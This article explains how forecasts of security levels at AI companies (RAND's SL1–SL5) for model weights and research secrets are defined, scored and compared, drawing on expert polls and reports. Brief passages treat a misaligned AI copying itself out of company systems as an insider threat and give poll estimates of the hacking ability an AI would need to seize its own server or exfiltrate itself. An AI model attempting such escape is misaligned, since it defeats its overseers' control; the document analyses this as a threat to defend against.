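# Forecasting security at AI companies: how multi-year predictions are made, read and checked

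## Security levels, model weights and algorithmic secrets

Forecasters of AI security predict how well AI companies will protect their most valuable assets in the coming years, and against which attackers. These assets are the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished research ideas and methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Thieves and rival governments might want both. Most forecasters state their predictions on a scale of five security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale runs from SL1, which means protection against amateurs, to SL5, which means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged at the time that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

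Estimates of how long it would take to reach SL5 range from about one year to about five. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to the near-future scenario AI 2027, expects a top-priority government effort to get from SL3 to SL5 in approximately 12 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, writes in an essay that if national security depended on this kind of protection tomorrow, the United States would "still be years away" from having it. A company that will need SL5 in January 2030 can start in January 2029 if the work takes one year, but should have started in January 2025 if it takes five. The estimates differ partly because forecasters make different assumptions about who does the work and how urgently, and partly because they do not all define the levels the same way.

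### What there is to steal

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's monitoring. They still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need to know the model's architecture, though they may be able to work it out from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, warned in a talk that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

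A stolen algorithmic secret, by contrast, is valuable for what the thief can build with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion report on such secrets, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. An adversary who obtained the method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, without gaining a model itself from the theft. Together, according to the report, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a training method, but one who lacks them can still sell it to someone who has them.

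Those who might want model weights or algorithmic secrets include criminals, competitors, disgruntled employees and foreign intelligence services. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), states have the strongest motive when AI systems begin to do AI research, because a model that can speed up the development of its successors is worth more inside the company than as a product. A state that cannot steal such a model may want to sabotage it. The draft standard also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself outside the company's systems as a kind of insider threat.

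As things to guard, weights and secrets have little in common. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, mostly in data centres, and a company can restrict how much data leaves the building. Dean assumes that a thief has to move about 2 terabytes in a month. Spread evenly, that is around 6 megabits per second, roughly one high-definition video stream. If the company caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that rate, the same theft takes more than eight years. (RAND's experts argued over whether such caps are practical. Some thought them an extremely useful tool, while others thought that they would cripple legitimate use.)

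A bandwidth cap does not protect algorithmic secrets. Dean takes 1 kilobyte as the amount worth stealing, which would pass through the same capped connection in a fraction of a second. He says stealing model weights requires around a million times more bandwidth than stealing secrets, but his figures imply about two billion times more. Secrets can also leak without a network. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading US company had fairly broad access to its research ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

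From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires model weights to stay on servers and off laptops, which prevents a whole class of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any company could isolate its research insights so completely, since people have to discuss them to work. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher knows only part of the research and the company controls the flow of information between the parts. A company may therefore be at different security levels for weights and insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to pursue level 4 for weights while staying at level 2 for insights. A forecast that gives a single level for a company doesn't specify which asset the level applies to.

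Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the second picks up some of the first one's abilities. Developers do this with their own models to get versions that are cheaper to run. An outsider can do it too, by sending a large number of questions to a public service and training on the answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, so physical security at the data centre doesn't prevent it. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal or mimic a model, but someone predicting "theft" has to decide whether it counts.

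### The attackers and the levels

RAND first sorted hostile operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their money, time, people and starting position. It then defined each security level as the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Budget for the operation | Duration | Team | Infrastructure and access | Level that answers it |
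|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days | One person with limited professional expertise | None | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | One broadly capable person | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the company | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Several months | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure without access, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
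| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Up to $10 million | One year | 100 people from several professions | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Up to $1 billion | Years | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

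The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The wording in the last column is also weaker for SL5, which has only a plausible claim to stop most attacks.

To work out what each level requires, RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a single technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. Many are mundane, such as exploiting a software flaw when the company hasn't installed an available fix, finding a poorly guarded second copy of the weights on another machine, or bribing an employee. Other categories cover break-ins, eavesdropping, tampering by suppliers, and weaknesses unique to AI systems. The 2026 report on insights lists 44 vectors, including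 six specific to ideas, such as coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation or learning it from a former employee.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and with their help scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a technique scored above 1 for a class, RAND put the defences against it into the security level with the same number as that class. It judged eight of the 38 techniques likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that thinks only about criminals may never have considered them. The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. The benchmarks therefore also require layers of defence that can fail independently: two at SL3,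 four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

These scores are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers, at SL1 and SL2, but much less about the strongest, at the top two levels. Some believed that the measures listed under SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any forecast of a date for SL5 is subject to the same disagreement.

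The scores also describe a single attempt, so a company at a good security level can still lose its weights if it is attacked many times. If it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping any one operation and faces twenty independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

### Why anyone forecasts this

Protection at the upper levels takes years to build, so companies and governments must decide on it before they can see the need. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues deals mainly with measures that take a long time, including facilities that follow US intelligence rules for rooms where secret information is handled, a network with no outside connection, and AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and customers can't influence them after the design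 stage. Vetting staff is also slow, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can do it well enough without the government.

The task force aims to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could implement it within six months of choosing to. This is a target rather than a prediction, and so is Thiergart's remark in 2025 that the effort needed to happen in one to two years.

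The essay from IFP argues that companies left alone will probably invest too little in security. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not. The essay therefore proposes a government-led programme over two to three years, including secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. But moving early also has drawbacks. Protecting research ideas at the top security levels can mean travel restrictions, no work from home and perhaps living quarters on site, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify such measures. A decision-maker therefore needs to estimate when the models will become worth a state's best efforts and how long the defences will take to build. An error of a few years in either estimate means introducing protections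 too soon or not having them when they are needed.

### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that an event will happen by a stated date. An invented example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that a leading US company reaches SL4 by the end of 2027". The forecast needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding afterwards whether the event took place. A single outcome cannot refute it, since events with a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. When the question is "in which year?", forecasters often summarise their answer as a median or a mode, and the two can differ for the same forecast. Suppose someone gives SL5 a 35 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 25 per cent in 2029 and 20 per cent later or never. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the point by which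 arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2028.

A conditional forecast applies only if some other event happens. Dean's 12-month forecast is conditional because he assumes a top-priority government effort, and if no government makes one, the figure is neither right nor wrong. An overall probability is the sum of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its condition. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of reaching SL5 by some date with full government backing and a 10 per cent chance without it, and the chance of that backing is 25 per cent. The overall probability is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 22.5 per cent, so two people who quote 60 and 22.5 per cent may not disagree.

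A scenario forecast describes one possible future as a story with dates and numbers. In Dean's supplement, China steals the weights of the most advanced US model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and the theft helps to push the government into the effort that ends in level 5. Writing a scenario requires the author to explain how events lead to one another, which giving a bare probability does not. But the full scenario is less likely than it feels, because every step has to happen. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, all five happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

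The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If the forecaster says 80 per cent on two questions and only one of the events happens, the average score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 per cent every time. Exaggerating also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 80 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

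The formula can be used only once someone has established whether o is 0 or 1. That is hard for security levels because AI companies do not publish theirs. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, but she described this as her own assessment.

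## How the definition of a level changes the forecast

Even if every AI company published its security level, forecasters could still disagree about whether "SL5 by 2028" had come true, because RAND (2024), Dean and the SL5 Task Force define the top level differently. All three assume an attacker of class OC5, but their definitions cover different assets and set different standards for how often the defence has to work. In the comments under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, one participant took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years.

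| Definition of the top level | What the defender protects | Attacker | How well the defence must work | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5, RAND | Model weights | OC5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations | None stated, though an OC5 operation lasts years |
| WSL5, Dean | Model weights | OC5 | 95% chance of defeating an attempt | Theft in under two months |
| SSL5, Dean | The most important 10 KB of the last month's information | OC5 | 95% chance of losing no more than 1 KB | None stated for the attempt |
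| ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Research insights that the company chooses | OC5 | Same wording as SL5, with defences against 44 attack vectors | None stated |
| SL5, Thiergart and colleagues | Designated models, research, and the models' inputs and outputs | OC5 | "Could plausibly thwart" operations | None stated |
| SL5, comment under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* | Model weights | A Chinese operation among the top three cyberattack priorities of the year | 80 to 90% chance that it fails | Two years |

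The date is ambiguous too, since "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Dean puts SSL5 in 2028 in his text but in December 2027 in his table. If the leading US company reached SSL5 in March 2028, only the forecast in the text would be right.

### What the wording requires

RAND gives no number for "most". If it means more than half, a system that stops 51 of every 100 OC5 operations is good enough, whereas Dean asks for 95. RAND's feasibility scores can't supply the number, because its experts generally scored each technique against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. The scores therefore indicate what an attacker can do to a weakly defended company, not how often the same attacker would succeed against one with SL5 protection.

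Thiergart and colleagues drop the word "most" but keep "plausibly". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology about the same project, goes further and describes security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states. The difference matters because a plausible claim can be wrong. If a state stole the weights from a company that fully met the draft standard, one judge could conclude that the company had been at SL5 and another that the theft proved it had not.

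The definitions also differ on what counts as an attack. Most cover only theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the integrity and availability of the assets. If a foreign agency secretly corrupted a model's training data without copying anything, it would defeat SL5 as they define it but not Dean's WSL5. Thiergart and colleagues also let each company decide which models need SL5 protection by setting its own capability thresholds. The building rules vary too, depending on whether the company worries only about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

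### Two definitions for algorithmic secrets

Dean's definition for secrets limits how much information a company can lose. The company ranks the past month's information by usefulness and takes the top 10 KB. It is at a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than 1 KB of that to the corresponding attacker. One kilobyte of plain English is a paragraph of 150 to 200 words. The rule is exact, but applying it would require someone to rank the information and then find out what the thief had learned.

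Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, through defences instead. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged whether attackers could use each technique and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers to find where a draft level was too weak or too strong. Each level includes all the measures for protecting model weights at the level with the same number, and adds others.

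The additions range from network controls to staff screening, but the central principle is compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research informally on a need-to-know basis. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who gets a job at the company should reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

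These two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same leak. If a rival learns a training method from a former employee three months after its invention, while it is still secret, the loss doesn't count under Dean's rule because the method is more than a month old. Under the RAND framework, it counts if the company had chosen to protect the method. It may also be serious, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations keep their advantage for only weeks and others possibly for years. But their framework lets the company choose what to protect. It describes what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, so a forecast of "ISL5 by 2028" is incomplete until the forecaster names the insights.

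Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "WSL" for RAND's original weight levels, while Dean uses it for his own versions, which include the 95 per cent and two-month figures. A statement that a company is at WSL4 may therefore refer to either.

### From one attempt to two years

Dean's 95 per cent applies to a single attempt, and the forum commenter's 80 to 90 per cent applies to two years. To compare them, one has to assume how many attempts fit into two years. If each takes two months and the next begins as soon as the last one ends, there are twelve. Assume also that they are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of stopping all of them is then:

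0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

A company that meets Dean's definition throughout the two years would have a 46 per cent chance of losing its weights, and would fall well short of the forum definition. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights for two years, a company must stop each attempt with probability 0.90^(1/12), or about 99.1 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, it needs about 98.2 per cent. Going from 95 to 99.1 per cent requires cutting the attacker's chance of success on each attempt from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

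The result is worse for secrets because there is new information to protect every month. If each month is an independent test, a company with a 95 per cent chance of passing each one has a 29 per cent chance of passing all 24 in two years.

Other assumptions about the attempts give very different answers. In every row below, an attacker's first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success.

| Assumption about the attempts | Calculation | Chance of no theft in two years |
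|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent attempts | 0.95¹² | 54% |
| Twelve attempts that all succeed or all fail together | 0.95 | 95% |
| A 3% chance of a hidden flaw that lets every attempt succeed; otherwise twelve independent attempts | 0.97 × 0.9794¹² | 76% |
| An attacker who learns, gaining one percentage point after each failure | 0.95 × 0.94 × … × 0.84 | 26% |
| Two long, independent operations | 0.95² | 90% |
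| Three attackers with twelve independent attempts each | 0.95³⁶ | 16% |

Attempts are correlated when the same hidden fact affects all of them, such as whether an engineer accepts bribes or a supplier has built a back door into a chip. If that fact alone decides the outcome, the twelfth attempt ends like the first and the two-year figure stays at 95 per cent. The company is no safer against the first attempt than before. The difference is that the failures are concentrated in the 5 per cent of cases where the flaw exists, and in those cases the thief always succeeds. Learning works in the other direction, because an attacker who fails in January may know by March which doors are locked. (Defenders learn too, if they notice the attempt.)

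Twelve fresh attempts by one state are probably too many. An OC5 operation lasts years by definition, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions of this kind continue for years before anyone discovers them. An attacker who is already inside the network doesn't start again every two months. Dean's "under 2 months" may limit only the time for copying. At the data rates he lists for 2027, copying the whole file would take exactly two months, for example 10 terabytes at 5 terabytes a month. His figures for December 2026 don't fit this reading, because 8 terabytes at 2.5 terabytes a month would take more than three months. If the two months are only the last stage of a long operation, there may be one or two attempts in two years. With two, the result is 90 per cent, the top of the forum commenter's range. So Dean's definition may be far weaker than the forum one or about the same, depending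 on the number of attempts, which neither Dean nor the commenter gives.

The number of attackers also matters. The forum definition covers only a Chinese effort, but other states may want the same weights. If three attackers each make twelve independent attempts over two years, a company needs about a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90 per cent chance of no theft. If all three rely on the same flaw, their attempts are correlated and the required chance of stopping each one is lower.

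### Which site, which company, which evidence

A company keeps its weights in several places that are not equally secure. For theft, the weakest site is a better measure of security than the average. Suppose two data centres each have a 99 per cent chance of stopping an attempt and a third has a 90 per cent chance. The average is 96 per cent, which meets Dean's threshold, but an attacker who can tell the sites apart will go to the third, which falls below it. Thiergart and colleagues adopt this reading explicitly. Their draft requires every facility on the protected network, including remote offices, to meet all the SL5 requirements, and each enclave of machines with direct access to the weights to sit in a single facility.

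The protected network has no outside connections and supports development, training and internal use. A company can't offer a model to the public over it, so the company may reach SL5 for its internal models while the models its customers use stay at a lower level. A forecast for "the company" should specify which models it covers.

A forecast should also specify which company it covers. Dean forecasts for "OpenBrain", an invented name for whichever US company leads in AI, which may not be the most secure. He thought that at the end of 2024 companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at WSL2, whereas Google might already have been at WSL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places "most AI labs" at levels 2 to 3, a range that covers both. The choice of company can change a probability a great deal. If four companies each have an independent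 20 per cent chance of reaching SL5 by some date, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them does, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance that all four do. Their actual chances are linked, for instance because a government programme might help them all. Someone worried about a rival state getting hold of any advanced model should care more about the second figure, because the state would need to steal from only one company.

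Forecasters must also decide what would count as evidence that a company had reached a level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard as a set of changes to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An auditor can check that controls are in place, but those controls may not stop an attacker. For example, the draft requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. A company could fully meet this requirement and still be vulnerable. It could also approve its own buildings, since the draft makes the chief security officer or the site's security manager the accreditation authority.

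Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements rather than a complete standard, so a company that lacks several of the measures is probably below the level, but one that has them all may still fall short. RAND's separate study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care treats requirements, verification and enforcement as different elements, and a forecast that mentions only the requirements leaves out the other two. The requirements can also change while the level's name stays the same. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had narrowed the set of insiders covered by its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing ASL-3 protections.

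Direct tests of resistance would be better evidence, but it is hard to run enough of them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a company stops at least 95 per cent of attempts, testers would need to see 59 independent attempts all fail (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). That would take almost ten years if each attempt lasted two months and they ran one after another. For WSL5, each attempt would also have to match an OC5 operation. In practice, a judge will have to use controls, smaller tests and expert opinion to infer whether a company has reached the top level.

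### Levels between the levels

Dean gives each company two sets of levels, one with decimals and one rounded down. In the decimal version, the leading US company's weight security rises from 2.2 at the end of 2024 to 2.7 a year later. He doesn't explain what the decimals mean, so 2.7 could be read in several ways.

The number might describe the attacker. RAND calls its classes "thresholds along a continuum", so a company at 2.7 might withstand attackers seven-tenths of the way from OC2, with a budget of $10,000, to OC3, with $1 million. That is a budget of about $700,000 on a linear scale, or about $250,000 on a logarithmic scale, which suits the way budgets grow between classes. Neither figure accounts for insiders, who also belong to OC3 and need hardly any money.

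The 2.7 might instead describe the defences, meaning that the company has all the measures for level 2 and 70 per cent of the additional ones for level 3. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker will look for the missing 30 per cent. Or the figure could express Dean's uncertainty. Someone who sees a 70 per cent chance that a company is at level 3 and a 30 per cent chance that it is at level 2 has an average estimate of 2.7. On this last reading the company has probably reached level 3 already, which the other readings rule out.

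Rounding down is reasonable if a level is a threshold, since a company that can't stop OC3 attackers 95 per cent of the time isn't at level 3. But rounding also hides gradual progress and exaggerates small differences. The rise from 2.2 to 2.7 disappears because both become 2. For April 2027, Dean puts the leading US company at 3.8 and its Chinese rival at 4.2. These become 3 and 4, so a gap of 0.4 turns into a whole level. The US company's security for secrets rises from 3.9 in August 2027 to 5.0 in December, which the rounded table shows as a jump from 3 to 5.

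Rounding down to a whole level also affects how a forecast scores. If Dean predicts 3.8 and the true value is 3.0, his forecast counts as correct even though it was off by 0.8 of a level. If he predicts 3.0 and the true value is 2.9, it counts as wrong.

### Do formal levels measure security?

Another commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* doubted that such scales measure security at all. The commenter argued that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with "enforcement of policy", and that even if a company enforced its policy perfectly, a perfect policy might not exist. The commenter, who had worked in formal security, recalled telling people that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted. They would refuse it, then usually adopt an inadequate substitute and treat it as equivalent.

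The SL5 draft gives this objection some support. Thiergart and colleagues call for a network cut off from the outside world but allow encrypted links between distant facilities. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure those links against a state. If no one can, a company could comply with the rule about links and still leave its most dangerous attackers a way in.

People outside a company need some way to discuss its security, and a scale can give them one. RAND wrote its 2024 report to promote a "shared understanding" of how a company's measures translate into actual security, because governments and the public have a stake in the outcome and can't see a company's internal plans. The forum exchange is a small example of how this can help. The critic first asked "Which SL5?", since other industries have similar labels, and then took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese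 state's three most important goals, on a par with its own survival. The first commenter answered by quoting RAND's definition of OC5. The critic admitted the misunderstanding, but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in regular use from such an attacker for two years. The two still disagreed, but now about the chance of one particular event, with the same asset, attacker and period in mind.

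## What security experts predict, and how long they say protection would take

The two forum commenters agreed on one event to forecast but still disagreed about its probability. The AI 2027 team asked more people similar questions in two anonymous polls at events held by FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Dean describes the participants as security professionals. On 16 November 2024, 27 of the 30 people at a workshop said whether they agreed with three statements. On 23 January 2025, about ten people on a video call estimated probabilities and lengths of time.

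### The November poll

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights by choice, unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority within six years, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier AI effort would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

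Most participants expected a theft, but 78 per cent is the share who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone who put the chance at 55 per cent would agree, as would someone who put it at 99 per cent. Suppose those who agreed gave it 60 per cent on average, the neutral participants 50 and those who disagreed 30. The group's average would then be 56 per cent. If those who agreed gave it 95 per cent instead, the average would rise to 84 per cent, but the table would look the same.

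The statement about companies acting by choice combines several claims. Someone could disagree with it because they thought a law would be enough without government help, or because they expected a company to reach SL5 unaided. It also has no deadline. The 17 who agreed evidently didn't expect companies to reach SL5 alone, but their answers don't show how likely they thought the government was to step in.

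The 15 who disagreed with the statement about the six-month programme may have had very different times in mind. Someone who thought the work would take seven months would disagree, and so would someone who thought it would take ten years. The result therefore can't show whether Dean's 12 months or the longer estimates are closer to the truth. The statement also allows the government to start as late as November 2030. Someone who expected companies to have done much of the groundwork by then could agree with it, while believing that a start from scratch in 2024 would take years.

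With only 27 respondents, the percentages are imprecise. If they had been a random sample of security experts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 78 per cent who expected a theft would run from about 59 to 89 per cent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of 100 samples.) For the 63 per cent who doubted that companies would act alone, the interval runs from 44 to 78 per cent, so this could be a minority view among experts in general. For the 22 per cent who thought six months would be enough, it runs from 11 to 41 per cent.

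However, the participants were not a random sample, because they had chosen to spend a Saturday at an AI security workshop. People who think AI companies are badly protected are more likely to do that. People who know first-hand what the most capable states can do may have stayed away or been unable to share what they knew. With 2,700 self-selected participants and the same 78 per cent, the interval would shrink to between 76 and 79 per cent, but the group could be just as unrepresentative. The actual participants had also come for a session on scenario planning, so they may have influenced one another before they answered.

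### The January poll

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% |
| If a state steals frontier US weights in 2027, chance that the US government finds out in under a month | 46.9% |
| If the US government learns that China stole an AI that solves every task in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, chance that it intervenes urgently and raises security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% |
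| Chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project, even after selection to prevent this | 51.0% |
| The same for a Chinese government project | 31.7% |
| If China's AI can do one-day hacking tasks, length of task the US AI must manage to gain an extra month's lead through sabotage within three months | 23.2 days |
| Length of hacking task an AI must manage to take control of its own server in an SL4 data centre | 271.1 days |
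| Length of hacking task an AI must manage to copy itself out of an SL4 data centre | 303.4 days |

The task lengths are hacking horizons, meaning the time a team of five top professionals would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

These participants did give probabilities, but Dean reports only the average for each question. An average of 41.5 per cent could come from ten people who all said something close to 40, or from five who said 10 and five who said 73. If we assume the answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and treat the group as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average would be about 24 to 59 per cent.

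Dean may have received nine answers or ten. He gives a group size of ten and a response rate of 90 per cent, which suggests nine, but elsewhere he writes of ten participants. Ten is more likely if people answered in whole percentages and Dean took a simple mean, because nine whole numbers can't average 41.5.

A mean is a poor summary of the task lengths because one very large answer can dominate it. If nine people had said 79 days and one had said 2,000, the mean would be 271.1 days, which is the poll's figure for an AI taking over its own server. Dean treats this figure and the one for an AI copying itself out as roughly a year. The individual answers could support a much shorter time, and without them it is hard to give these figures much weight.

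The November and January results are compatible, although the November group may look more pessimistic about a six-month programme. The outcome given a 32.8 per cent chance in January requires the government both to intervene urgently and to succeed within six months. The January participants must therefore have put the chance of success, given an urgent intervention, at 32.8 per cent or more on average. Someone who put that chance at one in three would have answered "disagree" in November, so the same person could be among the 56 per cent who disagreed then and also contribute to the 32.8 per cent average in January.

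The two questions about spies are easier to compare, because the same people answered both. If they misjudged how well selection works in general, both numbers are probably off in the same direction. But they may have known much more about recruitment in California than in China. Both questions also concern a government project that screens its staff for spies, so the 51 per cent isn't an estimate of the chance of a spy at an existing company.

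Dean used several of the averages in his scenario but raised two, for the Stargate-sized cluster and for detecting a theft, to fit its faster pace. Both polls are now almost two years old, and newer expert consultations have focused on what protection requires. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a report that combined experts' yes-or-no judgements on attacks and defences into a five-point scale. The scale is useful for choosing defences, but the November problem applies here too. If eight in ten experts consider a technique feasible, it doesn't follow that it works eight times in ten. The scores also don't include dates.

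### Estimates of present levels

How long SL5 will take depends partly on where companies start. The estimates that place most leading companies around SL2 or SL3 have different dates. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, made his "informed guess" in February 2024, in the talk behind *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Dean's estimate is for December 2024, and Thiergart's is from May 2025. She added that a few of the most advanced companies might be starting on parts of SL4, while some seemed to be at a much lower level.

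These estimates barely changed over 15 months, although companies were spending more on security. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team had two part-time people in 2022. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double. A company can grow its team this much and still be "between SL2 and SL3" partly because the levels are far apart. The estimates are also too rough to show progress within a level.

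Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers might already protect research insights with measures similar to those at the lower security levels, though they did not inspect the companies. There is agreement that nobody has reached the highest level. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP essay that proposes a government-led programme, that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states.

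The people behind these estimates know one another's work and share sources. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report, and Ladish said conversations with Nevo and a co-author had influenced his thinking a lot. RAND thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, and so do Thiergart and colleagues. Such people are probably better informed than anyone outside the companies. But their agreement on "SL2 to SL3" is weaker evidence than several separate inspections with the same result would be, because one mistaken impression could have reached all of them.

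### From one year to five

The highest figure, five years, comes from RAND's work, though others have reported it differently. Ladish took it from the ten-page interim report of 2023 and said that some of the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years. He added that he didn't know enough to judge the estimate, and invited the audience to prove it wrong. The trade publication SecurityWeek, writing about the full report in 2024, applied the figure to putting the necessary measures in place, such as hardware that decrypts the weights only inside itself and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND is less specific in its concluding chapter, where it states that some of the efforts "may require years to implement".

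The five-year figure is therefore best read as how long the slowest parts of the work could take. Neither Ladish nor SecurityWeek gave it as the expected time for all of SL5.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, gives a shorter time in his newsletter AI Lab Watch. He argues that a company can't simply decide to operate at SL5 when it needs to, because doing the work in less than "a couple years" is probably prohibitively expensive. He says in a footnote that he doesn't know the details of the costs or how much of the work has to happen in sequence. He is passing on impressions from conversations with security people, so his estimate is useful as a sign of what they believe but doesn't count as a separate calculation.

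Other estimates are of how long it would take to create the option of SL5, meaning that a company could switch to it quickly if it chose to. Thiergart's task force began working towards this in March 2025. In her talk that May, she spoke of having the option within three years, "ideally shorter", and said the effort was probably already about three years late. The task force then had about 40 members. By the time of the draft standard in March 2026, its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from leading AI companies.

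| Source | Estimate | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek, on RAND's report | Could take five years | Not stated | The necessary measures are in place |
| AI Lab Watch | A couple of years, unless money is almost no object | A company decides to operate at SL5 | SL5 in operation |
| Nevo | Two to three years | A government-led programme begins | The option of SL5 |
| Thiergart | Three years, ideally less | May 2025 | The option of SL5 |
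| Thiergart and colleagues | By 2028 or 2029 | March 2026 | An option that a company can use within six months |
| Dean | About 12 months | SL3, with a top-priority government effort | SL5 for weights in operation |

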